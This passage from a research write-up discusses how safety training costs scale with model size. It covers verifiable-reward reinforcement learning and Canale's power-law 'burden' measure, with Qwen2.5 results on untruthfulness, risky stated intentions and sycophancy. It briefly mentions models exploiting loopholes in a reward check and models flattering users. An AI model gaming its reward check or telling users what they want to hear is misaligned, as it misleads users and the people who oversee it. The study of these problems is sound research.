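For tasks such as arithmetic, developers can check answers automatically and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct ones, which avoids learned scores. A model can then raise its reward only by passing the check, although a poor check may still have loopholes. Both studies could have checked answers to the medical and Quora questions this way, but they used the correct answers to build DPO pairs, so they do not show whether reinforcement learning would have improved the same 0.1B models more. *Retaining by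 Doing* found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised tuning, so the comparison is worth running in small models.

### Measuring the cost at a fixed level of safety

Even with suitable settings at every size, drops in benchmark scores may be hard to compare across models, because the same training can change one model's behaviour more than another's. Suppose a 1B model loses 1 point and then gives acceptable answers to 70% of difficult requests, while a 70B model loses 2 points and reaches 95%. The 1B model might lose 5 points if it were trained until it also reached 95%.

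Canale proposes to fix the target first, for example a maximum rate of harmful answers, and to measure how much capability each model has lost by the time it reaches that target. Another version of the proposal measures the effort required, such as the amount of training compute. For each kind of risk, the burden $B$ for a model of size $N$ would follow a power law:

$$B(N) = a\,N^{\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than model size. Canale found no earlier work that measures this burden directly. Most comparisons of risks across model sizes cover only two to five sizes within one family, and papers define the level of safety differently. With so few sizes, one badly chosen setting could create a false crossover or hide a real one.

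In a first test on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 72B parameters, Canale measured the compute needed to correct untruthful answers and risky stated intentions. The estimated exponents relating compute to model size were −0.05 for untruthful answers and 0.48 for risky intentions. These imply that the 72B model, which is 144 times as large as the smallest, needs about 0.8 and 11 times as much compute, respectively. Because the compute per training example is roughly proportional to model size, the larger models needed far fewer examples. For sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimated exponent of 0.89 was too uncertain to show whether the compute needed grows more slowly than model size.

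The test used one recipe at every size, so the exponents may partly reflect how well that recipe suited each model. It also measured training effort, which can fall relative to size while the loss of capability stays the same or grows. Applying the capability version to preference training would require tuning the settings separately at each size, training every model to the same target, and then comparing each model's benchmark scores before and after training.
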